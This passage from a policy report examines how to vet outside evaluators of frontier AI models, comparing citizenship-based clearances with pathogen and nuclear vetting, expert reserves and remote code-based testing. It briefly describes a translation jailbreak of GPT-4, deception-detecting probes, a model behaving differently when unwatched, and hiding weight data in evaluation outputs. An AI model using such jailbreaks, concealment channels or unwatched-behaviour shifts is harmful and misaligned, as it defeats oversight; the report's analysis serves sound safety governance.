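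Fixed costs make the disadvantage worse for small groups. Compliance requires a security officer, legal advice and suitable equipment, and most of these costs don't shrink with the size of the group. If they came to a hypothetical $300,000 a year, a group with a budget of $4 million would spend 7.5% of it on compliance, and a group with $500,000 would spend 60%. A group that does two evaluations a year would have to add $150,000 to the price of each.

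Nationality can also exclude a whole organisation. Only an organisation set up under US law can hold a US facility clearance, and several evaluators that American developers already use started abroad, including Apollo Research and Faculty in London and Irregular in Israel. Each could do the work through an American subsidiary, but the US government would then examine the foreign parent.

Large American defence contractors are best able to meet all these conditions. Many have excellent cybersecurity staff. But they depend on the government for much of their income and may sell products built on the models they would be testing, so they would have more to lose than a small non-profit by publishing an unwelcome result.

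### What a narrower pool might miss

A smaller pool of evaluators is more likely to miss a flaw. The low estimate above for a year's notice is 40 evaluators without the citizenship rule and 19 with it. If each evaluator had an independent 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw, all 40 would miss it 13% of the time, and all 19 would miss it 38% of the time. This comparison overstates the loss for a developer that only ever invites ten evaluators, since it doesn't need 40. It also leaves out the fact that people with similar training and careers tend to overlook the same things, and in that respect it understates the loss.

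Nobody seems to have directly compared a citizens-only team with an international team using the same frontier model. The indirect evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. The chip used a classified cipher called Skipjack and a mechanism that let officials with a warrant recover the key. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study the cipher, and they reported that it was sound. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the key-recovery mechanism that let users keep the encryption but block the government's access.

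The five experts' assessment of Skipjack has held up. Cryptographers in Israel found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling soon after the government declassified the cipher in 1998, but nobody has publicly broken the full version. Blaze succeeded because he examined a part of the system that the experts' first report hadn't covered. He was American, so the case isn't evidence about excluding foreign nationals. It does suggest that a small, officially chosen panel can answer its own question correctly while an uninvited outsider finds a more important problem.

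Language skills are a more obvious reason to include foreign nationals. Researchers at Brown University showed in 2023 that GPT-4 refused almost all of a set of dangerous requests in English but answered most of them when they were translated into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. However, the researchers used Google Translate, so an American who spoke only English could have found the same weakness. Native speakers would matter more for subtler tests, such as whether a model can write convincing propaganda in Tagalog.

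Even the US Defense Department relies on uncleared foreigners for some of its security testing. Since 2016 it has invited anyone in the world to report flaws in its public systems, and by 2024 it had processed more than 50,000 reports, though that total doesn't show how many were serious or came from abroad. The testers work entirely from outside, without a login, so the programme supports opening black-box tests to everyone but is weak evidence about who should have access to the weights.

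A citizenship rule would probably hurt interpretability research most. Jailbreaking a public product takes persistence, and thousands of people can work on it, but few people anywhere can build a new detector for deception. Excluding half of those few could leave a question unexamined for years.

### Why nationality isn't irrelevant

Foreign governments recruit researchers. China does so through talent programmes such as Qiming, which Just Security describes as courting leading international scientists, some with no previous connection to the country. Most people who join such a programme are taking a job, but a government that pays a researcher is also well placed to ask for more than the job involves.

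In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked at Google, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. At one point, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was at work there.

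A state also has more power over its own citizens than over other people. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to assist the country's intelligence services. A researcher who is loyal to her adopted country may still have parents in Shanghai, through whom the Chinese state could put pressure on her. Refusing her access for this reason is unfair to her, but the risk is real. A naturalised citizen with parents there would face similar questions in a clearance interview.

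Ding's conduct was a better warning sign than his nationality. Google employed a great many Chinese citizens who stole nothing, and presumably few of them had an undisclosed post at a Chinese company and a colleague covering for their absence. A check on outside jobs and travel could have found evidence of this conduct.

### Judging contacts and conduct

American arms regulations already give some vetted foreign nationals access to unclassified military technology. Section 126.18 of ITAR applies to foreign companies that receive this technology from the United States and employ people from third countries. A Canadian firm can give such an employee access if the Canadian government has cleared him or if the firm screens him for "substantive contacts" with countries such as China. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and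 business ties there. The firm must also keep screening records, which the U.S. Department of State covers in *Technology Security/Clearance Plans, Screening Records, and Non-Disclosure Agreements*.

The section doesn't apply directly to an American developer's evaluators, but Just Security proposes it as a template. Most people would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on official sanctions lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also need a review of their contacts. Anyone who could move raw weights or turn off safeguards would be vetted under guidelines close to the government's own.

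Screening for foreign ties instead of nationality would admit a Canadian with no worrying ties and flag an American with an undisclosed second salary from abroad. It would help Chinese evaluators less, because someone who grew up in Beijing will almost certainly have continuing contact with Chinese citizens, including relatives. If the developer treats every such contact as disqualifying, it will in effect exclude people by nationality again. To avoid this, it would have to distinguish ordinary family ties from payments, hidden affiliations and contact with officials.

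Even trained investigators misjudge researchers' foreign ties. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and naturalised US citizen, for allegedly hiding ties to China from the Energy Department. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the department's forms hadn't required him to disclose those ties. A developer's security office would have less information and no court reviewing its decisions, so it would presumably make more such mistakes and learn about fewer of them.

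### Accepting an ally's clearance

Allied governments could vet their own citizens. They already confirm each other's clearances for joint military work. According to DCSA, when a citizen of a NATO country works for an American contractor on a NATO project, her government certifies her clearance directly to the US government. Her access lasts only for that contract. Governments confirm the clearances of foreign companies in the same way and renew the confirmation each year.

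The British government could put a researcher who wants access to model weights through Developed Vetting, using intelligence records that no developer can search, and tell the developer only whether she passed. She would still need a sponsor in Britain, and the arrangement would not help Indian or Chinese researchers unless they had lived in an allied country long enough for its officials to vet them.

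Allied evaluators' access also depends on the United States wanting them to have it. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release, but in September 2026 ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had left it out of pre-release tests for the first time. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed course by October after British lobbying.

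The official's explanation had nothing to do with whether AISI's staff were trustworthy, so better vetting wouldn't have helped them. An agreement between the two governments might help if it specified when allied testers get access and on what grounds either side may withhold it.

European evaluators may have another route to access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to examine them. Its powers are set out in published law, unlike the classified threshold in the American order. But developers are reluctant to give a regulator access, and RUSI says nobody has yet defined how much access is adequate. A European expert might gain the right to test a model and then spend months arguing over whether that includes access to its activations.

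### The law on hiring

A developer or research group that decides to accept only citizens may also break American employment law. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more staff from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents, but not people on work visas. The Act allows such discrimination where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

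A group hiring for a classified contract can therefore insist on citizens for the jobs that need a clearance, but it can't rely on the exception merely because it thinks citizens would reassure a developer. Export controls don't normally justify a citizens-only rule either, since they treat permanent residents and refugees like citizens. The Justice Department made that argument in 2023 when it sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, though it dropped the case in 2025.

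The law is poorly suited to outside evaluators, because a developer isn't hiring or firing anyone when it turns away another organisation's employee. If a developer will admit only citizens, the research group that employs the evaluators could lose its contract unless it stops hiring non-citizens. But the group could be sued for doing that, because a customer's preference isn't one of the law's exceptions.

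## Schemes that match vetting to the depth of access

Clearance rules would turn away many evaluators who need only limited access to a model. Two American systems, one for laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens and the other for nuclear power plants, check individuals without making the whole field secret, and they admit most foreign nationals. Several proposals for AI fall between these systems and a full clearance.

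Suppose a Brazilian computer scientist teaches at an American university on a work visa. She wants weight-level access to a model that its developer plans to release in thirty days, so that she can try a deception detector she has built on the model's activations.

### Pathogen laboratories

After anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators killed five people in 2001, Congress required the FBI to check everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The rules for pathogens and toxins that threaten human health are in part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

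The laboratory first registers with the government and names the people who will have access. Each of them sends the FBI a form and a set of fingerprints. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and security records and reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which approves or refuses access. This usually takes only weeks, partly because the check doesn't include interviews with the applicant's friends. An approval lasts up to three years.

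The law lists most of the grounds for refusal, including a serious criminal conviction or a pending charge, illegal drug use, past commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and unlawful presence in the country. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, can't get access unless they are permanent residents. The CDC can also refuse someone whom the authorities reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or of being a foreign agent. Anyone it refuses can appeal in writing.

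By 2009 the FBI had checked more than 30,000 people and found grounds to refuse roughly 200. The low refusal rate may mean that people who expect to fail don't apply, or that a search of records finds little.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Ivins had a long history of psychiatric problems, yet he kept working with pathogens for years after the new rules took effect. An expert panel concluded in 2011 that information already in his records should have kept him out. Since 2012 laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to assess each person's suitability themselves and keep reassessing it.

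Vetting did not prevent a different kind of failure at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. For about a decade, its staff sent out anthrax samples they believed were dead. In 2015 the Army discovered that some were alive and had gone to nearly 200 laboratories.

The rules have also made research more expensive. In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared published papers with research funding and found that the cost per paper on these pathogens had risen two- to fivefold. Vetting probably accounts for only a small part of the increase, because the rules also require inventories, inspections and locked rooms, and funding had risen sharply at the same time.

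The Brazilian scientist would almost certainly pass a check like this one, and it wouldn't limit what she could publish. But the developer would learn little from it about whether a foreign intelligence service had recruited her, because the FBI would find a connection only if somebody already suspected it.

### Nuclear power plants

Temporary contractors at nuclear plants are a closer equivalent to the visiting evaluator. A plant typically stops its reactor for about a month every 18 to 24 months to refuel it, and hundreds of contractors arrive to do specialised work. Many then travel to the next plant.

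Under section 73.56 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the company that runs a nuclear power plant decides who may enter the protected areas without an escort. The applicant consents to the checks and provides her personal history. The company confirms her identity and, if she is a foreign national, her immigration status. It contacts former employers, reads her credit record and sends her fingerprints for an FBI criminal records search. She also takes a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests. A company official then decides whether she is trustworthy and reliable. The process usually takes from a few days to a few weeks.

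There is no fixed list of disqualifying facts, but the company can reject an applicant for lying or withholding information. It must tell rejected applicants why and let them challenge the decision before managers who took no part in it. Once someone has access, colleagues must report any worrying behaviour. The company repeats the records checks every five years, or every three for people who could do more damage, such as the plant's computer network administrators.

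Plants share their vetting records, so when a worker moves to another plant, the new one only has to update her file. An evaluator who moves between developers would benefit from the same arrangement.

The checks have also missed people. Sharif Mobley, an American labourer, passed them and worked at several plants between 2002 and 2008. Yemen arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Investigators found no sign that he had harmed a plant, and he may have been radicalised only after his original checks.

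AI developers lack the law behind this system. Congress requires nuclear companies to submit fingerprints and lets them see the FBI's results. IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for changing employment law so that AI companies can screen their staff. If a similar law covered outside evaluators, the Brazilian scientist could get approval once and use it with every developer. The approval would still have to come before the thirty days began, because even a two-week check would use up nearly half of them.

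### Designs for people with clearances

Most proposals for AI would use the government's existing clearance system. The simplest would require every evaluator to hold a full clearance. This would let developers benefit from intelligence records, but the Brazilian scientist couldn't apply, and an American colleague who applied today would get the clearance about seven months after the test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres, whose staff already have clearances, as outside assessors for the cyber testing under Executive Order 14409. These centres are private bodies, often run by universities or non-profits, that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. The paper names centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses,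 MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

The order has the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. The proposal aims to separate these jobs by having a research centre assess the model while federal agencies keep the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for government use. The proposal has an advantage over FedRAMP because cloud companies generally hire their own assessors, whereas the centres wouldn't depend on developers for money.

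These centres would depend on the government instead. The Defense Department sponsors several of them and is also a customer for frontier models. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on national security AI, makes it policy to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". A centre that recommended delaying a model would therefore disappoint its sponsor. Its findings might also stay secret.

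The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. These would describe what a partner does, so that an organisation could judge its own eligibility. This would help operators of critical infrastructure most. A university laboratory would benefit only if research were one of the qualifying functions.

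A centre under a civilian agency might suit evaluators better than the defence centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one at the Commerce Department that would evaluate models and could compete with industry for staff. The Energy Department's laboratories employ many foreign nationals on unclassified work, so a Commerce laboratory could presumably do the same. At the defence centres, the Brazilian scientist would probably have to give her detector to cleared staff to run.

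### A reserve of experts

The government could also clear experts before it needs them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a national reserve drawn from companies, universities, non-profits and independent researchers. Members would keep their ordinary jobs. The government would start their clearances as soon as it recruited them and call them up in a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights.

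Reservists would count as special government employees, a category for people expected to work no more than 130 days a year. This limit would allow about six thirty-day tests a year if they worked only on weekdays. As government employees, they might also avoid the ban on contractors building up a cache of cleared staff.

Recruiting members beforehand matters because hiring, like clearance, is slow. The institute found that even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict it so heavily that the holder can do little useful work. Transferring a clearance from one agency to another can also take weeks or months. The institute recommends joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, so that members don't meet one another and the agencies for the first time in an emergency. It suggests holding them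 alongside AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.

Conflicts of interest are harder to solve, because many of the best candidates work for developers and own shares in them. A reservist from one developer who tested a rival's unreleased model could learn the rival's methods and might profit from a bad result. The institute suggests keeping people with conflicts away from certain information and decisions. Excluding anyone with a financial interest in a frontier developer from pre-release testing would be safer, but it would remove much of the talent the reserve is supposed to attract.

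The proposal excludes non-citizens because of the clearance rules, though it acknowledges that they make up a significant share of AI talent in the United States. The Brazilian scientist would be ineligible for the reserve even if nobody in the country understood deception detectors better.

The government has ordered something similar. Section 5(b) of NSPM-11 gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" a strategic reserve of AI talent from outside government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the reserve's future members as top experts. Section 5(b) doesn't mention clearances, citizenship, pay or model testing, so the agencies could build a reserve of evaluators or one whose members never see an unreleased model.

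### Government checks for a developer's guests

The remaining proposals for vetting would leave more of the decision with developers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, looked at seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. They then compared four approaches for AI developers:

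| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards under a new law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that supply the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The study lists wider access to government personnel vetting under self-regulation with government help, the approach it expects to provide the least security. That reflects the weakness of the voluntary approach as a whole, not of vetting, which Congress could also include in a law with binding standards. The pathogen and nuclear systems already work this way, combining checks on people with site inspections and a government power to withdraw permission to operate. If a developer could use federal vetting without accepting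 inspections, it might check its guests carefully but leave the weights on a badly protected server.

The study is about developers' own security, so somebody would have to extend its vetting proposal to evaluators. The developer could then choose whether to nominate the Brazilian scientist. If it did, federal investigators could search their records and return a recommendation, but nobody has written the rules that would determine whether she qualifies.

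IFP includes vetting in a proposed two- to three-year national effort to make SL5 security available. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA would work with DCSA to design screening for AI staff with sensitive access, while trying not to slow hiring too much. Intelligence agencies would speed up clearances for key people in industry, mainly so that companies could receive classified warnings. The government would also test defences every quarter, including with an insider's login. Tests using an insider's login would show what a disloyal evaluator could steal, which a background check cannot do.

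Under the plan, people would reach the weights through narrow interfaces that security staff had examined and that limited how much data could pass. The most flexible access to highly sensitive material would take place on networks with no outside connection. A developer could vet people according to which kind of access they have, with a records check for those who use the narrow interfaces and something close to a clearance for those on the isolated networks.

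The Brazilian scientist could run her detector through a narrow interface if the interface had been designed to let users read activations. Otherwise she would need the isolated network, and its stricter vetting might exclude her. Her chances of getting access could therefore depend more on the software's design than on anything in her past.

### Sending code instead of a person

Another approach keeps the evaluator away from the weights. She writes a program and sends it to the developer. The developer's staff check that it doesn't do anything forbidden, run it on the system that holds the weights, and inspect the results before sending them to her.

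OpenSAFELY, a platform built at Oxford in 2020, lets medical researchers analyse the health records of most people in England without seeing any individual's record. Researchers write their programs using made-up data with the same structure as the real records. The platform then runs the programs on the real data, and trained checkers examine the results before they are released. It keeps a public log of the programs it runs. Its first major study covered more than 17 million adults and identified which groups faced the highest risk of dying from Covid-19.

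For the Brazilian scientist, the developer could supply a small, harmless model with the same structure as the secret one. Her detector might be a linear probe, which turns the activations at one layer into a single score:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of multipliers and b is a constant. The program multiplies each activation by its multiplier, adds up the results and adds b. It learns w and b from examples of honest and deceptive answers. This training has to happen where the secret model is kept, because the right multipliers differ between models. The program can then score 500 new answers.

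Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes of this kind in 2025 on a Llama model with published weights. Their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers. They did not consider it reliable enough as a defence on its own, and a new model might behave differently.

The Brazilian scientist's 500 scores would take up one kilobyte at two bytes each. A thief who hid pieces of a one-terabyte model in the scores would need a billion runs, which would take about 1,900 years at one run a minute. But a single score could contain the number of layers in the model, so checkers still have to look for hidden messages, even though they won't find them all.

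### What the pilots have shown

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University funded by the National Science Foundation, lets researchers study a model's activations remotely. They send it short programs that read or change the activations, and it runs them on shared machines. It has hosted models with as many as 405 billion weights, far too large for most university computers. But those weights are already public, so the project doesn't show whether this method would prevent the theft of secret ones.

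In 2024, AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for remote research, piloted an evaluation in which AISI wouldn't see the weights and Anthropic wouldn't see the questions. They used chips that encrypt data while working on it and can produce a signed statement of which program is running. The evaluation worked, but the partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions as stand-ins for confidential ones. OpenMined has also helped outside researchers study the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion, using the companies' real data without taking it away.

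No public pilot seems to have let an outside researcher run her own program on the activations of an unreleased frontier model. The parts of such a system work separately, and building the whole system would probably be easier than persuading a developer to give up control of it.

### Who controls the test

In the basic version of remote testing, the developer approves the evaluator's program, runs it on the model and inspects the results. The developer could reject the most revealing test as a security risk. It could also run the program on a different checkpoint, by mistake or on purpose, and the evaluator might never know.

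Developers already have considerable freedom to arrange outside tests. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, a developer may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce a meaningful result. This is sensible if the developer wants to learn about its model, but it gives the public little assurance if the developer would prefer not to know. The forum also distinguishes assessors who check the developer's own work from those who apply independent methods. A remote system that accepted only the developer's standard programs would let assessors do little more than check the developer's work.

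A digital fingerprint would make it harder to switch models. Before the test, the developer would publish a short code calculated from the weights file. The chips running the test would calculate the code again and sign the result, and an inspector could later compare it with the code for the model that customers use. Any change to the weights would change the code, so a model trained further after the test would not match.

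The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from a server and forge such statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer normally has when it runs its own. An independent host, such as one of the proposed federal centres, would therefore give evaluators better protection against a dishonest developer, but the developer would then have to trust the host with its weights.

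A public log like OpenSAFELY's would make it harder to suppress tests. It could list each program the developer approved or refused, with a general reason, and with the code added only after the release.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are judgements that assume each design works as its supporters intend. Theft risk means the risk that an evaluator takes the weights.

| Design | Theft risk | Depth of testing | Size of pool | Speed | Independence from the developer | Freedom to publish |
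|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen-style check | Medium | Set by the developer | Large; most nationalities | Weeks | High, if the government decides | High |
| Nuclear-style authorisation | Medium | Set by the developer | Large; most nationalities | Days to weeks, and faster at the next developer | Low, since the developer decides | Set by contract |
| Full government clearance | Low | Up to the weights | Small; citizens only | Six to eight months | High, if the government decides | Low for classified work |
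| Federal research centres | Low | Up to the weights | Small; mostly citizens | Days, with cleared staff | High, but dependent on the government | Low to medium |
| Expert reserve | Low | Up to the weights | Small to medium; citizens only | Days, once it exists | Medium, since members may work for rivals | Low |
| Government checks for a developer's guests | Low to medium | Set by the developer | Potentially large | Unknown; perhaps weeks | Low | Set by contract |
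| Approved code | Very low | Activations, but little free exploration | Largest | Days, plus review of each program | Low, unless an outsider runs it | Medium to high |

No design does well on every criterion. Those with the lowest theft risk either exclude most foreign nationals or restrict what an evaluator can try. The designs can be combined, though, because most of them determine who gets access, while the approved-code design limits what those people can reach.

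### The case under a combined scheme

Suppose the Brazilian scientist passes a records check two months before the test, and every developer accepts the result. She spends those two months preparing her program on the harmless model. On the first day of the test, the developer publishes the fingerprint of the new checkpoint, and by the third day she has 500 scores.

The scores are higher when the prompts suggest that nobody is watching. This might be a sign of deception, or the detector might be reacting to the wording. She rewords the prompts, which needs no new review, and the difference remains. She then asks to alter the activations slightly to see whether the model's answers change. That takes a new program and two days of checking, but she still doesn't need to see the weights.

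In the third week the scores stop making sense, and she wants to look through the raw activations for a pattern she can't yet describe. The approved programs are no use for this, and her records check doesn't qualify her to work inside the enclave.

A cleared researcher from a federal centre could examine the raw data on her behalf. The two could discuss summaries and agree on what to try next, while the data stayed inside. This would be slower than doing it herself, and her partner might miss a pattern she would see at once. If the thirty days ended before they found an answer, she could publish the scores and explain which question remained open, and the developer would have to decide whether to release the model anyway.
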